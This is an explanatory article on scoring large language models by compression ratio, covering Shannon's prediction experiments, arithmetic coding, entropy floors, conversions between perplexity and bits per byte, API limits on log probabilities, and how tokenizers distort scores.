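# Compression ratio as a measure of large language models, and its pitfalls

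## Why compression can score a language model

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and any program that predicts text can also compress it. The better the predictions, the fewer bits (zeros and ones) the encoded text takes up. Researchers therefore score a model by the size of the encoded text relative to the original. This score is generally called the "compression ratio", though it comes in several units. Its main attraction is that it requires only the model and some text, but it is easier to misread than it looks.

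Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are short words, parts of longer words, and punctuation marks. A fixed procedure called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens before the model processes it, and different tokenizers cut the same text into different numbers of tokens (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026, *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*). Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, report that a token in English averages four to five characters and that one of the models they studied chooses among 100,278 distinct tokens. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of its probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest over the other tokens.

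A chatbot writes by using these probabilities to pick one token after another. To get a compression score, an evaluator instead feeds the model an existing text and records how much probability the model assigned to each actual next token.

Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous body of text, adjusting it to give more probability to the tokens that actually follow. This produces a base model. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning (training by reward), then turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Compression scores are mostly for base models because, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, a post-trained model predicts structured exchanges of query and response rather than text in general. They also relied on the belief, common at the time, that a model acquires its intelligence in pretraining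 and keeps roughly the same amount afterwards. Reasoning models, which owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning, have made that belief harder to hold.

The test should use held-out text, meaning text that the developers kept out of the training data. Models can memorize passages they were trained on, and the test is not meant to measure memorization.

### Prediction and short codes

To encode a text is to replace it with a string of bits from which somebody else can recover it exactly. A wasteful code spends the same number of bits on every letter. Morse code is thriftier, with a single dot for E and long sequences for rare letters. A language model allows something better still, because the code can change at every step to suit what came before. A continuation that the model rates as nearly certain costs a small fraction of a bit. A surprising one costs many bits, and each halving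 of its probability adds one more. (A standard technique, arithmetic coding, turns the probabilities into an actual file of almost exactly the length they imply.)

Shannon worked this out in 1951, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, with a person in place of the model. He had the subject guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, and gave the right letter after each guess. Counting spaces as letters, the subject got 89 of 129 right, or 69%. Most mistakes came at the start of words and syllables, where a sentence has the most ways to continue.

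Shannon then rewrote the passage, with a dash for every letter the subject had guessed correctly and the correct letter wherever the guess was wrong. This reduced text holds as much information as the original, because an identical twin of the subject, who would always make the same guesses, could recover the passage from it. The twin would guess each letter in turn, keep the guess if the reduced text had a dash, and otherwise copy the letter shown. The reduced text is therefore an encoded form of the original, and a better guesser leaves fewer letters to write down.

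Unlike two people, two computers running the same program can make identical predictions, because computers are deterministic, as Mahoney observes in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*. The machine that decodes a text can therefore repeat every prediction of the machine that encoded it.

Shannon estimated the information in English text by counting how many guesses a subject needed to find each letter. In one run, the first guess was right for 79 of 102 symbols, and only eight symbols took more than five guesses. The best first guess with no letters known is a space, which is right about 18% of the time, but when the subject knew 100 letters, the first guess was right in 80 of 100 cases. From the guess counts with 100 letters known, Shannon calculated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, or about one bit. If all 27 symbols were equally likely, each would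 carry about 4.76 bits.

The estimate is a range because a record of guesses shows how the subject ranked the letters but not how confident the subject was in each. A language model outputs the probabilities themselves, so it gets a single number on a given text. Scheibner and colleagues note that developers now train language models to play essentially the same game as Shannon's subjects. In their measurements, models given 100 characters of preceding text scored within Shannon's bounds, but the comparison is loose because their text, unlike Shannon's, included capitals and punctuation. The number of bits kept falling slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, far more than an experimenter could ask a person to use.

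Language models are also better than people at predicting the next token. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues asked 60 people to guess the next token of ordinary web text. They were right 29% of the time, against 56% for OpenAI's GPT-3. Even a model with 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), very small for the time, beat every participant. Some of the gap may arise because tokens are unnatural units for human readers. It narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words.

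*Entropy of Ukrainian* (Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) repeated Shannon's single-character experiment with 184 volunteers and sentences from Ukrainian news articles. It estimated 1.20 bits per character for people. Google's Gemma-3-27B, a base model, needed 0.717 on the same sentences, which were published after its training data ended. The human estimate depends heavily on which sessions are counted. It excludes the weakest 65%, on the grounds that volunteers lose interest, and including them raises it to 1.83. People beat the model only if all but the best tenth of sessions are excluded, and a cut that severe probably selects for lucky guessing.

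In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) used such predictions to compress one megabyte of English news from 2026, published about a year after the tested models were released. Uncompressed, each byte (roughly one character of English) takes eight bits. The common compression program gzip reduced this to an average of 3.02 bits. The smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen3 series, with 0.6 billion parameters, reduced it to 0.80 bits, and one with 14 billion reduced it to 0.60.

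### Compression as a test of intelligence

The idea that compression is related to intelligence is older than large language models. Huang and colleagues trace it through papers from 1998 to 2007. In one of the earliest, *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999), Matt Mahoney argued that answering the question "What are roses?" takes the same knowledge of the world as filling the gap in "Roses are ___".

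The later *Rationale* extends the argument to the Turing test, in which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its typed conversation from a person's. If a program gave every string of words the same probability that people implicitly give it, it could calculate how likely each answer is to follow a given question and choose its replies with those probabilities. Its replies would then follow the same pattern as a person's, so the judge could not tell them apart.

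Mahoney argues that people can be intelligent and still be hopeless at compressing text, because compression involves two tasks. The first is to judge that "roses are red" is likelier than "roses are rod" or "roses red are", which people do at once. The second is to assign codes using exact, repeatable probabilities, which is trivial for a computer and impossible for a brain. This answers the objection that poor compression by intelligent people counts against this view, but the guessing experiments raise another. People are also worse than quite small models at the first task, at least when they have to name the very next token. Skill at next-token prediction therefore can't be what made people more capable than a 125-million-parameter model in 2022.

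The same difficulty makes a fixed number of bits per character a poor threshold for intelligence. Mahoney (1999) held that 1.3 bits per character or less, the top of Shannon's range, "represents AI". No program had then reached it. By 2009 a conventional compression program had got below 1.28 bits per character on an extract from Wikipedia, but nobody considered it intelligent. Strictly speaking, the program had not passed Mahoney's test, because the extract differed from Shannon's text and was full of markup that compresses easily. Comparing two models on the same text is a more modest and more defensible use of compression.

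The computer scientist Marcus Hutter gave a more theoretical argument in 2000. He proved that an agent pursuing a goal in an unknown environment does best to assume that the environment is generated by the shortest program consistent with everything observed so far. Finding that program is the same problem as compressing the observations as much as possible. *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, the Hutter Prize's question-and-answer page, argues more simply that whoever compresses better can predict better, and that prediction is the key to acting well. Its example is a run of a thousand digits that begins 14159. Someone who takes the digits for random can neither compress them nor predict the next one, but someone who recognises the decimals of π can replace the whole run with a short program and continue it indefinitely.

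The page's example for ordinary text is a Wikipedia passage about web documents with twelve words missing. Simple pattern matching recovers two or three of them from nearby phrases. A reader of English can fill in several more, including one that requires counting the items in a list. The last few take some familiarity with markup languages. Each gain in understanding makes it possible to delete another word and still recover it.

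The prize dates from 2006. Jim Bowery suggested Wikipedia as the test text, and Hutter put up the money. According to web3.lu's *Compressing Human Knowledge*, the fund was originally 50,000 euros, and entrants earned 500 euros for each percent they cut from the compressed size of the first 100 million characters of one version of English Wikipedia. In 2020 Hutter raised the fund to 500,000 euros and enlarged the text to a gigabyte. The most recent winners listed on the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* page, Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll, compressed the gigabyte to about 111 megabytes in September 2024, including the decompression program. Each winning entry on the gigabyte file has beaten the previous record by between one and two percent, compared with three to seven percent on the smaller file. The contest has paid out just under 30,000 euros across both files.

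Large language models play almost no part in this contest, which uses one fixed, public file and penalises big programs. Evaluators of language models instead take an already trained model of any size and test it on text that is new to it. They borrowed the argument behind the contest, but it has a gap. Hutter's theorem concerns a perfect compressor, which nobody can build. It doesn't follow that, of two real models, the one that compresses news articles slightly better will also be better at mathematics. This has to be tested by experiment, and Huang and colleagues were among the first to do so broadly, with 31 public models and 12 sets of test questions.

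### What evaluators hope to gain

Language models are usually tested with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with scored answers, such as exam questions or programming problems. Somebody has to write the tasks and the answer key. The model also has to understand what the tester wants and reply in a form the tester can mark. Base models are bad at this, so their scores can understate their abilities. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) points out that a compression score avoids this problem because it uses only the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of an existing text. Nobody has to write an answer key either, because the model's predictions are scored against the text itself.

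The score is also continuous. Bowery (2020), in *Hutter Prize Goes Big*, contrasted the Turing test, which a machine either passes or fails, with a contest that rewards each increment of progress. Multiple-choice questions have a milder form of the same defect, since a model that improves from hopeless to nearly right on a question still gets no credit. Compression registers smaller differences, as Tan and colleagues found when they measured 80 models on text collected in July 2026. Among the five Qwen3.5 base models they list, each larger model compresses English news further. The smallest, with 0.8 billion parameters, compresses the articles to 10.81% of their original size, and the others reach 9.84%, 9.05%, 8.60% and 8.25%. Gemma-4-31B, from another family, reaches 7.46%, the lowest of the 25 models in their main comparison.

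A compression test is also easier to replace than a set of benchmark questions. Benchmark questions end up on the internet and then in training data, and replacing them takes expert labour, whereas a new compression test needs only newly published text. Tan and colleagues collect fiction, news, scientific papers, source code and encyclopedia articles soon after publication, with 500 samples in each of 14 categories, and filter out damaged and duplicated samples.

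People at the companies that build the most advanced models have recently come to share these hopes. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), describes the core of modern AI as "training a compressor." It argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which is closely related to the compression ratio, and use the results to inform shared safety standards.

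Using the score that way presents three main difficulties. First, the tokenizer affects the score regardless of what the model has learned. Schaeffer and Koyejo got different scores from untrained models just by changing the tokenizer. Second, a model can score well from memory if its training data contains the test text or close copies of it, a problem called contamination. Third, decoding the text requires the model, which may be much larger than the text. The smallest model Greene tried on one megabyte of news takes up 600 megabytes.

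## From next-token probabilities to a compression ratio

Each of these difficulties distorts the calculated size of a compressed file. The calculation takes only a little arithmetic and doesn't require making the file. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, would be used to make the file.

### Arithmetic coding

Arithmetic coding turns a whole text into a single number between 0 and 1. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and narrows it once per token. Each time, it divides the current interval among all possible next tokens, in proportion to the model's probabilities for them, and keeps the part that belongs to the actual next token.

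Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, each conditional on the tokens before it. The first token gets half of the interval from 0 to 1, say the upper half. The encoder divides that half among the possible second tokens, and the actual one gets a quarter of it, say from 5/8 to 6/8. The third token gets an eighth of that, say from 42/64 to 43/64. The final interval is 1/64 wide, which is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8.

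The encoder writes just enough binary digits to pick out this interval. The first digit selects the lower or upper half of the full range, the next selects half of that half, and so on. Six digits divide the range into 64 equal pieces, and the compressed text is 101010, the six-bit label of the piece from 42/64 to 43/64.

A second computer with the same model can reverse the process. It reads 101010 as the number 42/64, which lies in the upper half, so the first token must be the one assigned to the upper half. The decoder feeds that token to its model, gets the same probabilities as the encoder, and divides the upper half in the same way. It finds 42/64 between 5/8 and 6/8, which gives the second token, and one more round gives the third. The decoder also has to know where the text stops, and the model needs some input to predict the first token from. Guo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking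 LLMs by compression*, supply that input by putting a marker in front of the text.

A token with probability 1/2 halves the interval and so costs one bit. A probability of 1/4 amounts to two halvings, and 1/8 to three. In general, a token with probability p costs −log₂ p bits. The widths multiply, so the costs add up:

code length = −log₂ p₁ − log₂ p₂ − … − log₂ pₙ

In the example, this is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. The formula also works for probabilities that aren't powers of 1/2. A token with probability 0.9 takes 0.15 bits, which is possible because arithmetic coding doesn't give each token its own digits, so several predictable tokens can share a digit. Huffman coding, an older method, uses a whole number of bits, at least one, for every token, which is wasteful when the model is nearly certain.

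At the other extreme, a token with probability zero would take infinitely many bits, so a single one would make the total for the whole text infinite. Language models avoid this because their last step, a function called softmax, gives every token a probability above zero. Practical coders have to keep it above zero when they round. In *The Invocation Bottleneck in LLM-Based Lossless Compression*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) reserve at least one part in 2²⁴ for each token, so no token in their system can take more than 24 bits.

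### Why evaluators skip the compression

In the example, the final interval matched a six-digit label exactly. Usually it straddles a boundary, and the encoder needs an extra digit to specify a smaller interval that fits inside it. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, estimate the excess at about one bit for the whole text, plus a rounding loss that is negligible on ordinary hardware. *Lossless Compression* (2025), which uses the same method to evaluate time series models, gives a typical excess of under two bits per sequence. A megabyte of news at 0.6 bits per byte compresses to 600,000 bits, so two more make almost no difference.

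In *Real-Time Text Transmission via LLM-Based Entropy Coding over Fixed-Rate Channels*, Kunde, Chamberland and colleagues (2026) compared ideal and actual code lengths by encoding 10,000 tokens from each of five classic books with two models. With Meta's Llama 3.2, the ideal length and the output of a real arithmetic coder both averaged 0.91 bits per character, while Huffman coding averaged 0.96. With the older and much smaller GPT-2, the ideal length and the arithmetic coder's output both averaged 1.47.

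Evaluators therefore calculate only the ideal length. *LLM Compression*, the guide to one public implementation of Huang and colleagues' test, describes a program that adds up −ln p over all the tokens and divides the total by the number of characters times ln 2. Tan and colleagues also use the ideal length, and they leave out the space needed to store the model.

Real compression would be much slower. An encoder has the whole text, so the model can process many positions at once, but a decoder has to recover each token before the model can predict the next, so the model must run once per token. The public program that Yan and colleagues started from decoded Wikipedia text at 14.3 kilobytes a second on their hardware. At that speed, the Hutter Prize's gigabyte would take about 19 hours. They made decoding two to three times faster by moving most of the coding work onto the graphics processor,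 but each token still has to be decoded before the model can predict the next.

Real compression is also fragile. Mahoney's remark that computers are deterministic holds less well for the graphics processors that run today's models. These processors round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. In the 16-bit arithmetic that many models use, (2048 + 1) − 2048 comes to 0, because the format cannot represent 2049, while 2048 + (1 − 2048) comes to 1. The processor may add in a different order when it handles a block of tokens than when it handles one at a time. *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (Adler and Tang, 2026) explains why the resulting mismatches usually ruin decompression: one wrongly decoded token changes the context for every later prediction, so the rest of the text comes out as garbage. The paper's method tolerates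 small mismatches but uses some extra bits. A score doesn't need this fix, because tiny changes in the probabilities barely change a sum of logarithms.

### Why no model can reach zero

Even a perfect model would not compress text to nothing. If a source produces "yes" three times in four and "no" the rest of the time, with no pattern in the order, a model with exactly these probabilities uses 0.415 bits for each "yes" and 2 bits for each "no", an average of 0.811 bits per word. This is the entropy of the source, and no code can have a lower average. A model that gives both words a probability of 1/2 uses one bit per word. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 99% averages 1.67 bits, because it uses almost no bits for each "yes" but 6.64 for each "no".

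The same split applies to any source and any model. Write p for the true probability of a text and q for the model's. The cost of the text is −log₂ q, which equals −log₂ p + log₂(p/q). Averaged over everything the source might produce, this becomes:

expected code length = entropy of the source + divergence of the model from the source

The left-hand side is the cross-entropy. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative, and it is zero only if the model's probabilities match the source exactly. In the example it is 0.19 bits for the fifty-fifty model and 0.86 bits for the overconfident one. Training a language model to predict text means reducing the cross-entropy, and since the entropy is fixed, any reduction must come from the divergence.

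The entropy of real text is above zero because writers make choices that the earlier text doesn't determine, such as which witness a reporter quotes. This entropy is a floor on a model's average score across many texts, so a very low score on one text, which the model may have memorized, doesn't show that the model is close to the floor for texts of that kind.

Nobody knows where that floor is. As *Information Capacity* (2025) notes, models can only approximate the true distribution behind a body of text. An evaluator therefore sees only the sum of the entropy and the divergence, and can't tell how much a model could still improve. The difference between two models' scores on the same text is easier to interpret, because the entropy is the same for both and cancels. On a large enough sample, that difference estimates the difference between their divergences.

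One way to guess at the floor is to extrapolate. Tan and colleagues fitted a curve to their 80 models, and it levels off at a compressed size of 5.3% of the original as the number of parameters grows. When they fitted only the models that no smaller or equally large model beat, the curve levelled off at 5.0%. The estimate depends on which models are included, which suggests that it reflects the current way of building models at least as much as the text.

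The floor does not depend on the tokenizer, as *Byte Language Models* (2026) shows in a short proof. If a tokenizer always splits a text the same way, and the text can be recovered from the tokens, then each text corresponds to exactly one token sequence, which has the same probability as the text. The average of −log₂ p is therefore the same for any such tokenizer. The tokenizer can still change an actual model's score, because it can affect the divergence.

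### The scores and how to convert them

Researchers report the same code length under half a dozen names. The measures differ in their unit of information, in what the total is divided by, and in whether researchers take the reciprocal.

Most software reports the log-perplexity, also called the cross-entropy loss. This is the average negative log-probability per token, measured in nats rather than bits because it uses natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. The table converts a log-perplexity of 1.75 nats, on a text averaging 4.4 bytes per token, into the other scores.

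| Score | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Log-perplexity | average of −ln p over the tokens | 1.75 nats per token |
| Perplexity | e raised to the log-perplexity | 5.75 |
| Bits per token | log-perplexity ÷ 0.693 | 2.52 |
| Bits per character | bits per token ÷ characters per token | 0.574, if each character is one byte |
| Bits per byte (BPB) | bits per token ÷ bytes per token | 0.574 |
| Compression rate | BPB ÷ 8 | 7.2% |
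| Original size to compressed size | 8 ÷ BPB | about 14 to 1 |

The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, and the 8 is the number of bits in an uncompressed byte. Lower is better for every score except the last. The 1.75 is in nats, and reading it as bits makes the model look about 30% better than it is.

A perplexity of 5.75 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 5.75 equally likely tokens. Perplexity makes improvements look bigger than BPB does. If the log-perplexity in the example falls from 1.75 to 1.65, perplexity drops by 9.5%, from 5.75 to 5.21. BPB drops by only 5.7%, from 0.574 to 0.541, and the compression rate drops by the same proportion. So "10% lower perplexity" in one paper and "6% fewer bits" in another may describe the same gain.

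Scores per token are poor for comparing models because two models may split the same text into different numbers of tokens. They can also mislead when comparing one model's results on different texts. Kunde and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 needed 3.54 bits per token on both *Moby-Dick* and *Pride and Prejudice*. But Melville's text breaks into shorter tokens, so it took 0.89 bits per character, compared with 0.83 for Austen's.

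Characters and bytes are nearly interchangeable in English but not in many other languages. UTF-8, the usual text encoding, uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter, two for a Cyrillic letter and three for most Chinese characters. Gemma-3-27B's 0.717 bits per character on Ukrainian news is therefore only about 0.4 bits per byte. Many non-English texts also take up more bytes before compression, which may explain why, in Tan and colleagues' data, Gemma-4-31B compresses English encyclopedia articles to 6.98% of their size and non-English ones to 6.09%. The lower ratio is therefore not good evidence that the model predicts other languages better than English.

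Results converted to the same unit may still not be comparable, because the test texts and procedures can differ. Greene's 0.60 bits per byte for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model is a compression rate of 7.5%, close to the 7.46% that Gemma-4-31B reached on Tan and colleagues' news articles. But on those articles, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model had a worse rate of 8.35%. The two sets of news differ, and so do details of the procedure, such as how much earlier text the model can use.

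The most common mistake is to misread "ratio" or "rate", since authors define both in opposite directions. Delétang and colleagues, like Tan and colleagues, divide the compressed size by the original, so lower is better. Guo and colleagues divide the original by the compressed size, so higher is better. Their figure of 8.663 for the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 means the text shrank to 11.5% of its size. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) uses "compression rate" for the original size divided by the compressed size, and one of Yan and colleagues' charts uses it for one divided by BPB, so higher is better in both. The model in the worked example would score 7.2% under one definition of "compression rate", 13.9 under another and 1.74 under a third. Readers comparing two papers can check whether the better models in each have higher or lower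 numbers.

### Which models an evaluator can score

People who favour compression scores often call them model-agnostic, meaning that the method works for any model whatever its design. That is true as long as the evaluator can find out what probability the model gives to a text of the evaluator's choosing. The 80 models in Tan and colleagues' comparison include several different architectures, and gzip, which has no explicit probabilities, can be scored on the same scale because its output size can be measured. Delétang and colleagues point out that any compressor can also be treated as a predictor, with a code of L bits standing for a probability of 2 to the power −L.

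Masked language models, such as Google's BERT, fail the condition because they learn to fill in hidden words using the words on both sides. Given "The capital of France is Paris", BERT predicts "France" with "Paris" in view and "Paris" with "France" in view. Each prediction is valid on its own, but their negative log-probabilities don't add up to a code length, because a decoder would need each word to recover the other, and the total is usually too low.

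Diffusion language models start from a text that is all blanks and fill them in over several steps, in no fixed order. The probability of a finished text is an average over every possible order, and there are too many orders to check them all. Developers instead calculate the expected code length under a randomly chosen order, which is never less than the true code length. Suppose there were two equally likely orders, and the text had probability 1/2 under one and 1/8 under the other. The average probability is 5/16, so the true code length is 1.68 bits. The code lengths under the two orders are 1 and 3 bits, so the expected code length is 2 bits.

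Such a figure for a diffusion model is an upper bound, so the model compresses the text at least that well. If the figure beats an ordinary model's, the diffusion model really does compress the text better. If it doesn't, the diffusion model may be worse or the bound may be loose, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

Filling in several blanks at once can worsen compression further. If a text is equally likely to continue with "New York" or "Los Angeles", a model that predicts one word at a time needs one bit for the first word and almost nothing for the second, while a model that predicts both words at once and independently needs one bit for each. Yan and colleagues measured this loss in ordinary language models they had adapted to predict several tokens per step. At six tokens per step, compression was two to three times worse. They also proved that better training can't remove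 the loss as long as the model predicts the tokens independently.

A compression ratio is hard to calculate for the best-known commercial models. They compute next-token probabilities, but customers reach them through an interface that returns mainly the generated text. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page, which covers models up to GPT-6 Astra, a customer can request log probabilities only for the tokens the model produces, with at most 20 alternatives at each position. The interface has no option for submitting an article and getting back the probability of each of its tokens.

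An evaluator could submit the article one token at a time and look for the actual next token among the 20 alternatives. This takes one request per token, each with a longer text than the last. Surprising tokens are also the most likely to be missing from the list, and they matter most because they take the most bits to encode. When a token is missing, the evaluator learns only that its probability was lower than that of the twentieth alternative, which sets a minimum on the number of bits but no maximum.

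Reasoning models often don't return even this much. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." A bug report on the same forum, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, describes getting log probabilities from GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off. Full access would not entirely solve the problem, because the probability a reasoning model gives to an answer depends on the reasoning that came before it. An exact figure would require averaging over every chain of reasoning the model might have produced.

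Other companies' interfaces are no more helpful for this purpose. Google's cloud service shows the probability of each token Gemini chooses and of its top alternatives (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*), and the average that Google Cloud documents likewise covers only the generated reply. Anthropic lets developers call its Claude models with software written for OpenAI's interface, but its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page lists requests for log probabilities as "Ignored" and the corresponding response field as "Always empty".

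Even if a commercial interface returned all the next-token probabilities, outsiders would mostly be scoring post-trained assistants, and the test is meant for base models. Public comparisons therefore use models whose weights anyone can download. Only the developers of the leading commercial models can calculate a proper compression score for them, and everyone else has to rely on what those developers choose to publish.

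## How the tokenizer affects the score

Scores per token can rank two models in the wrong order if their tokenizers differ. Suppose two models are tested on the same 1,000-byte text. Model A's tokenizer cuts the text into 250 tokens, and the model needs an average of 2.4 bits per token, or 600 bits in total. Model B's tokenizer cuts it into 200 tokens, and the model needs an average of 2.9 bits per token, or 580 bits in total. Model B compresses the text better, even though its score per token is worse.

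| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 200 |
| Bits per token | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Perplexity | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Code length | 600 bits | 580 bits |
| BPB | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Model A can have a lower perplexity than model B even when B encodes the same text in fewer bits, because A's tokens are shorter and shorter tokens are easier to guess. For example, when a tokenizer splits "basketball" into "basket" and "ball", the second token adds almost no bits. This lowers the average number of bits per token, even if the whole word takes as many bits as before.

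Dividing the code length by the number of bytes solves the problem, because that number depends only on the text. Other fixed divisors work equally well. Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, divide by the number of words separated by spaces. Taylor and McCoy, who call their method the Weighted Perplexity Benchmark, recalculate each model's perplexity as if its tokenizer had produced as many tokens as that of Meta's Llama 3:

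adjusted perplexity = perplexity^(model's tokens ÷ Llama 3's tokens)

If model A's tokenizer were the reference, model B's perplexity would become 7.5 to the power 0.8, or about 5.0, which is below model A's 5.3.

Taylor and McCoy applied the formula to 18 base models on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The tokenizer of Mistral's Mixtral models produces 13.8% more tokens on this text than Llama 3's does, and the adjustment raised the perplexity of Mixtral 8x7B by 21.6%, from 4.10 to 4.99. It also reversed some rankings. Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters had a perplexity of 9.80, better than the 10.20 of Llama 3.2 with one billion, but the adjustment raised Qwen's perplexity to 10.63. Adjusted perplexity and BPB rank models in the same order because, on a given text, both depend only on the total code length.

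### Untrained models get different scores

Schaeffer and Koyejo quote eight papers and projects that describe BPB as independent of the tokenizer or fair across tokenizers. They reject that description because, if the tokenizer had no influence, all models that had learned nothing would get the same score, and they don't.

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE). The developer starts with a vocabulary of the 256 possible bytes and a large sample of text. A program finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in the sample, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay split into several.

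An untrained model gives every token in a vocabulary of size V the same probability, 1/V. Each token therefore costs log₂ V bits, and

BPB = tokens per byte × log₂ V

As the vocabulary grows, the text breaks into fewer tokens, but each token takes more bits because there are more to choose from. If the vocabulary is only the 256 bytes, each token covers one byte and takes 8 bits, so BPB is 8 and the text isn't compressed. On English web text, Schaeffer and Koyejo found the lowest BPB, 3.24, at a vocabulary of about 24,000, where the average token covers 4.5 bytes and takes 14.6 bits. With just over a million tokens in the vocabulary, the average token covers 5.1 bytes but needs 20 bits, and BPB rises to 3.93.

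A model that has learned nothing can compress English to 3.24 bits per byte (BPB), not far from the 3.02 that gzip achieved on Greene's news articles, because the tokenizer's vocabulary is a list of strings that are common in English. A tokenizer that learns nothing from text produces no such saving. If it cuts a text into blocks of k bytes, it has 256 to the power k possible tokens, so each block takes 8k bits and BPB is exactly 8 for every k.

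Models with random initial weights don't give every token exactly the same probability, but the difference is negligible. In a typical example, Schaeffer and Koyejo calculate that it adds 0.0045 bits to the 15 needed to encode a token.

The researchers repeated the exercise on other kinds of text, building a separate BPE tokenizer for each.

| Text | Vocabulary size with the lowest BPB | Lowest BPB | BPB at the largest vocabulary tested |
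|---|---|---|---|
| English | 24,114 | 3.24 | 3.93 |
| French | 26,977 | 3.32 | 3.97 |
| Russian | 117,360 | 1.83 | 1.96 |
| Hindi | 504 | 2.58 | 4.52 |
| Chinese | no minimum found | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| Program code | 8,271 | 4.25 | 5.37 |

The largest vocabulary was 262,144 for Hindi and 1,048,576 for the rest. Comparing scores between rows would be misleading, partly because some scripts need more bytes per letter, but the vocabulary size with the lowest score clearly varies a great deal. That size also doesn't indicate the best vocabulary size for a trained model. The vocabularies of GPT-2 (about 50,000 tokens), Llama 3 (128,000) and Gemma 3 (262,000) are all far larger than the one with the lowest score for English.

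The score also depends on how the vocabulary is built. A program normally splits the text into words before BPE starts merging, so no token can span two words. SuperBPE, a variant from 2025, drops this restriction in the later stages, so a phrase such as "of the" can become one token. At a vocabulary of 200,000, each token takes 17.6 bits to encode with an untrained model under either method, but SuperBPE cuts the text into fewer tokens. This lowers the untrained model's BPB on English by 0.88, which is more than the total BPB of 0.60 for a trained 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Greene's news.

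### How much of the difference survives training

The gap of 0.88 is much larger than we should expect between trained models. SuperBPE's vocabulary contains common phrases from the start, while a model with ordinary BPE has to learn that "the" often follows "of". Once it has learned this, encoding "the" after "of" takes very few bits. Two perfect models would have no gap, because the minimum average code length doesn't depend on the tokenizer. The gap between trained models lies somewhere between 0 and 0.88, but experiments on untrained models can't show where.

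The tokenizer still makes some difference. A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens but more options for each, and Delétang and colleagues had expected these two effects to cancel out. Schaeffer and Koyejo point out that the compression rate of Delétang and colleagues' trained models nevertheless changed with the vocabulary. In *Objective vs. Search*, Yavuz, Meister and Pimentel (2026) trained models with four kinds of tokenizer. Two build a vocabulary by merging short tokens, as BPE does, and two start with a very large vocabulary and prune it. Models with the merging tokenizers had lower BPB in most settings, though a test of grammar showed no consistent difference.

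The tokenizer's own effect on the score is hard to isolate because changing the tokenizer can also change the model's size. A larger vocabulary needs larger tables of parameters. In one collection of models that Schaeffer and Koyejo analysed, all had 24 layers and were trained on the same documents, but their parameter counts ranged from 0.98 to 1.60 billion depending on the tokenizer.

The tokenizer also changes the amount of computation. *Byte Language Models* compares models that read single bytes with models that use a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. A byte model processes about four times as many positions for the same text. The byte models had lower BPB at equal parameter counts, but the token models had lower BPB at equal training computation. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the byte models had two training aids that the token models lacked. But most of the gap at equal parameter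 counts closed when the researchers passed the data through the token models' layers four times, so the extra computation seems to explain much of the byte models' advantage.

### Why no score can be neutral

BPB might simply be the wrong correction, in which case a better one could remove the tokenizer's influence. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that this is impossible if the score must also have two other desirable properties. Their three requirements are:

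- With the tokenizer fixed, only a model whose probabilities match the true source gets the best expected score.
- Two systems that give every text the same probability get the same score, even if their tokenizers split the text differently.
- Untrained models get the same score under every tokenizer.

The tokenizer affects the probabilities that an untrained model gives to texts. For example, four two-letter texts can be made from *a* and *b*. If the tokenizer has only the tokens *a* and *b*, an untrained model gives each text a probability of 1/4. If the tokenizer also has the token *ab*, an untrained model gives each of the three tokens a probability of 1/3, so the text *ab* gets 1/3 and the other texts, which take two tokens each, get 1/9 each. After rescaling to make the total 1, *ab* has probability 1/2 and the others have 1/6 each.

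Suppose that the four texts are equally common, so the untrained two-token model is exactly right. Another model with the same two-token tokenizer could copy the probabilities of the untrained three-token model. It would begin with *a* two times in three, follow an *a* with *b* three times in four, and choose evenly after a *b*. The copy is wrong about the source, so by the first requirement it must score worse than the untrained two-token model. By the second requirement, it must score the same as the untrained three-token model, because it makes the same predictions. The untrained three-token model therefore scores worse than the untrained two-token model, which violates the third requirement.

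The two-token model needs 2 bits per text, and the three-token model needs 2.19 on average. If *ab* made up half of all texts and the others a sixth each, the three-token model would need 1.79 bits on average and the two-token model would still need 2. Which tokenizer gives its model an initial advantage therefore depends on the text.

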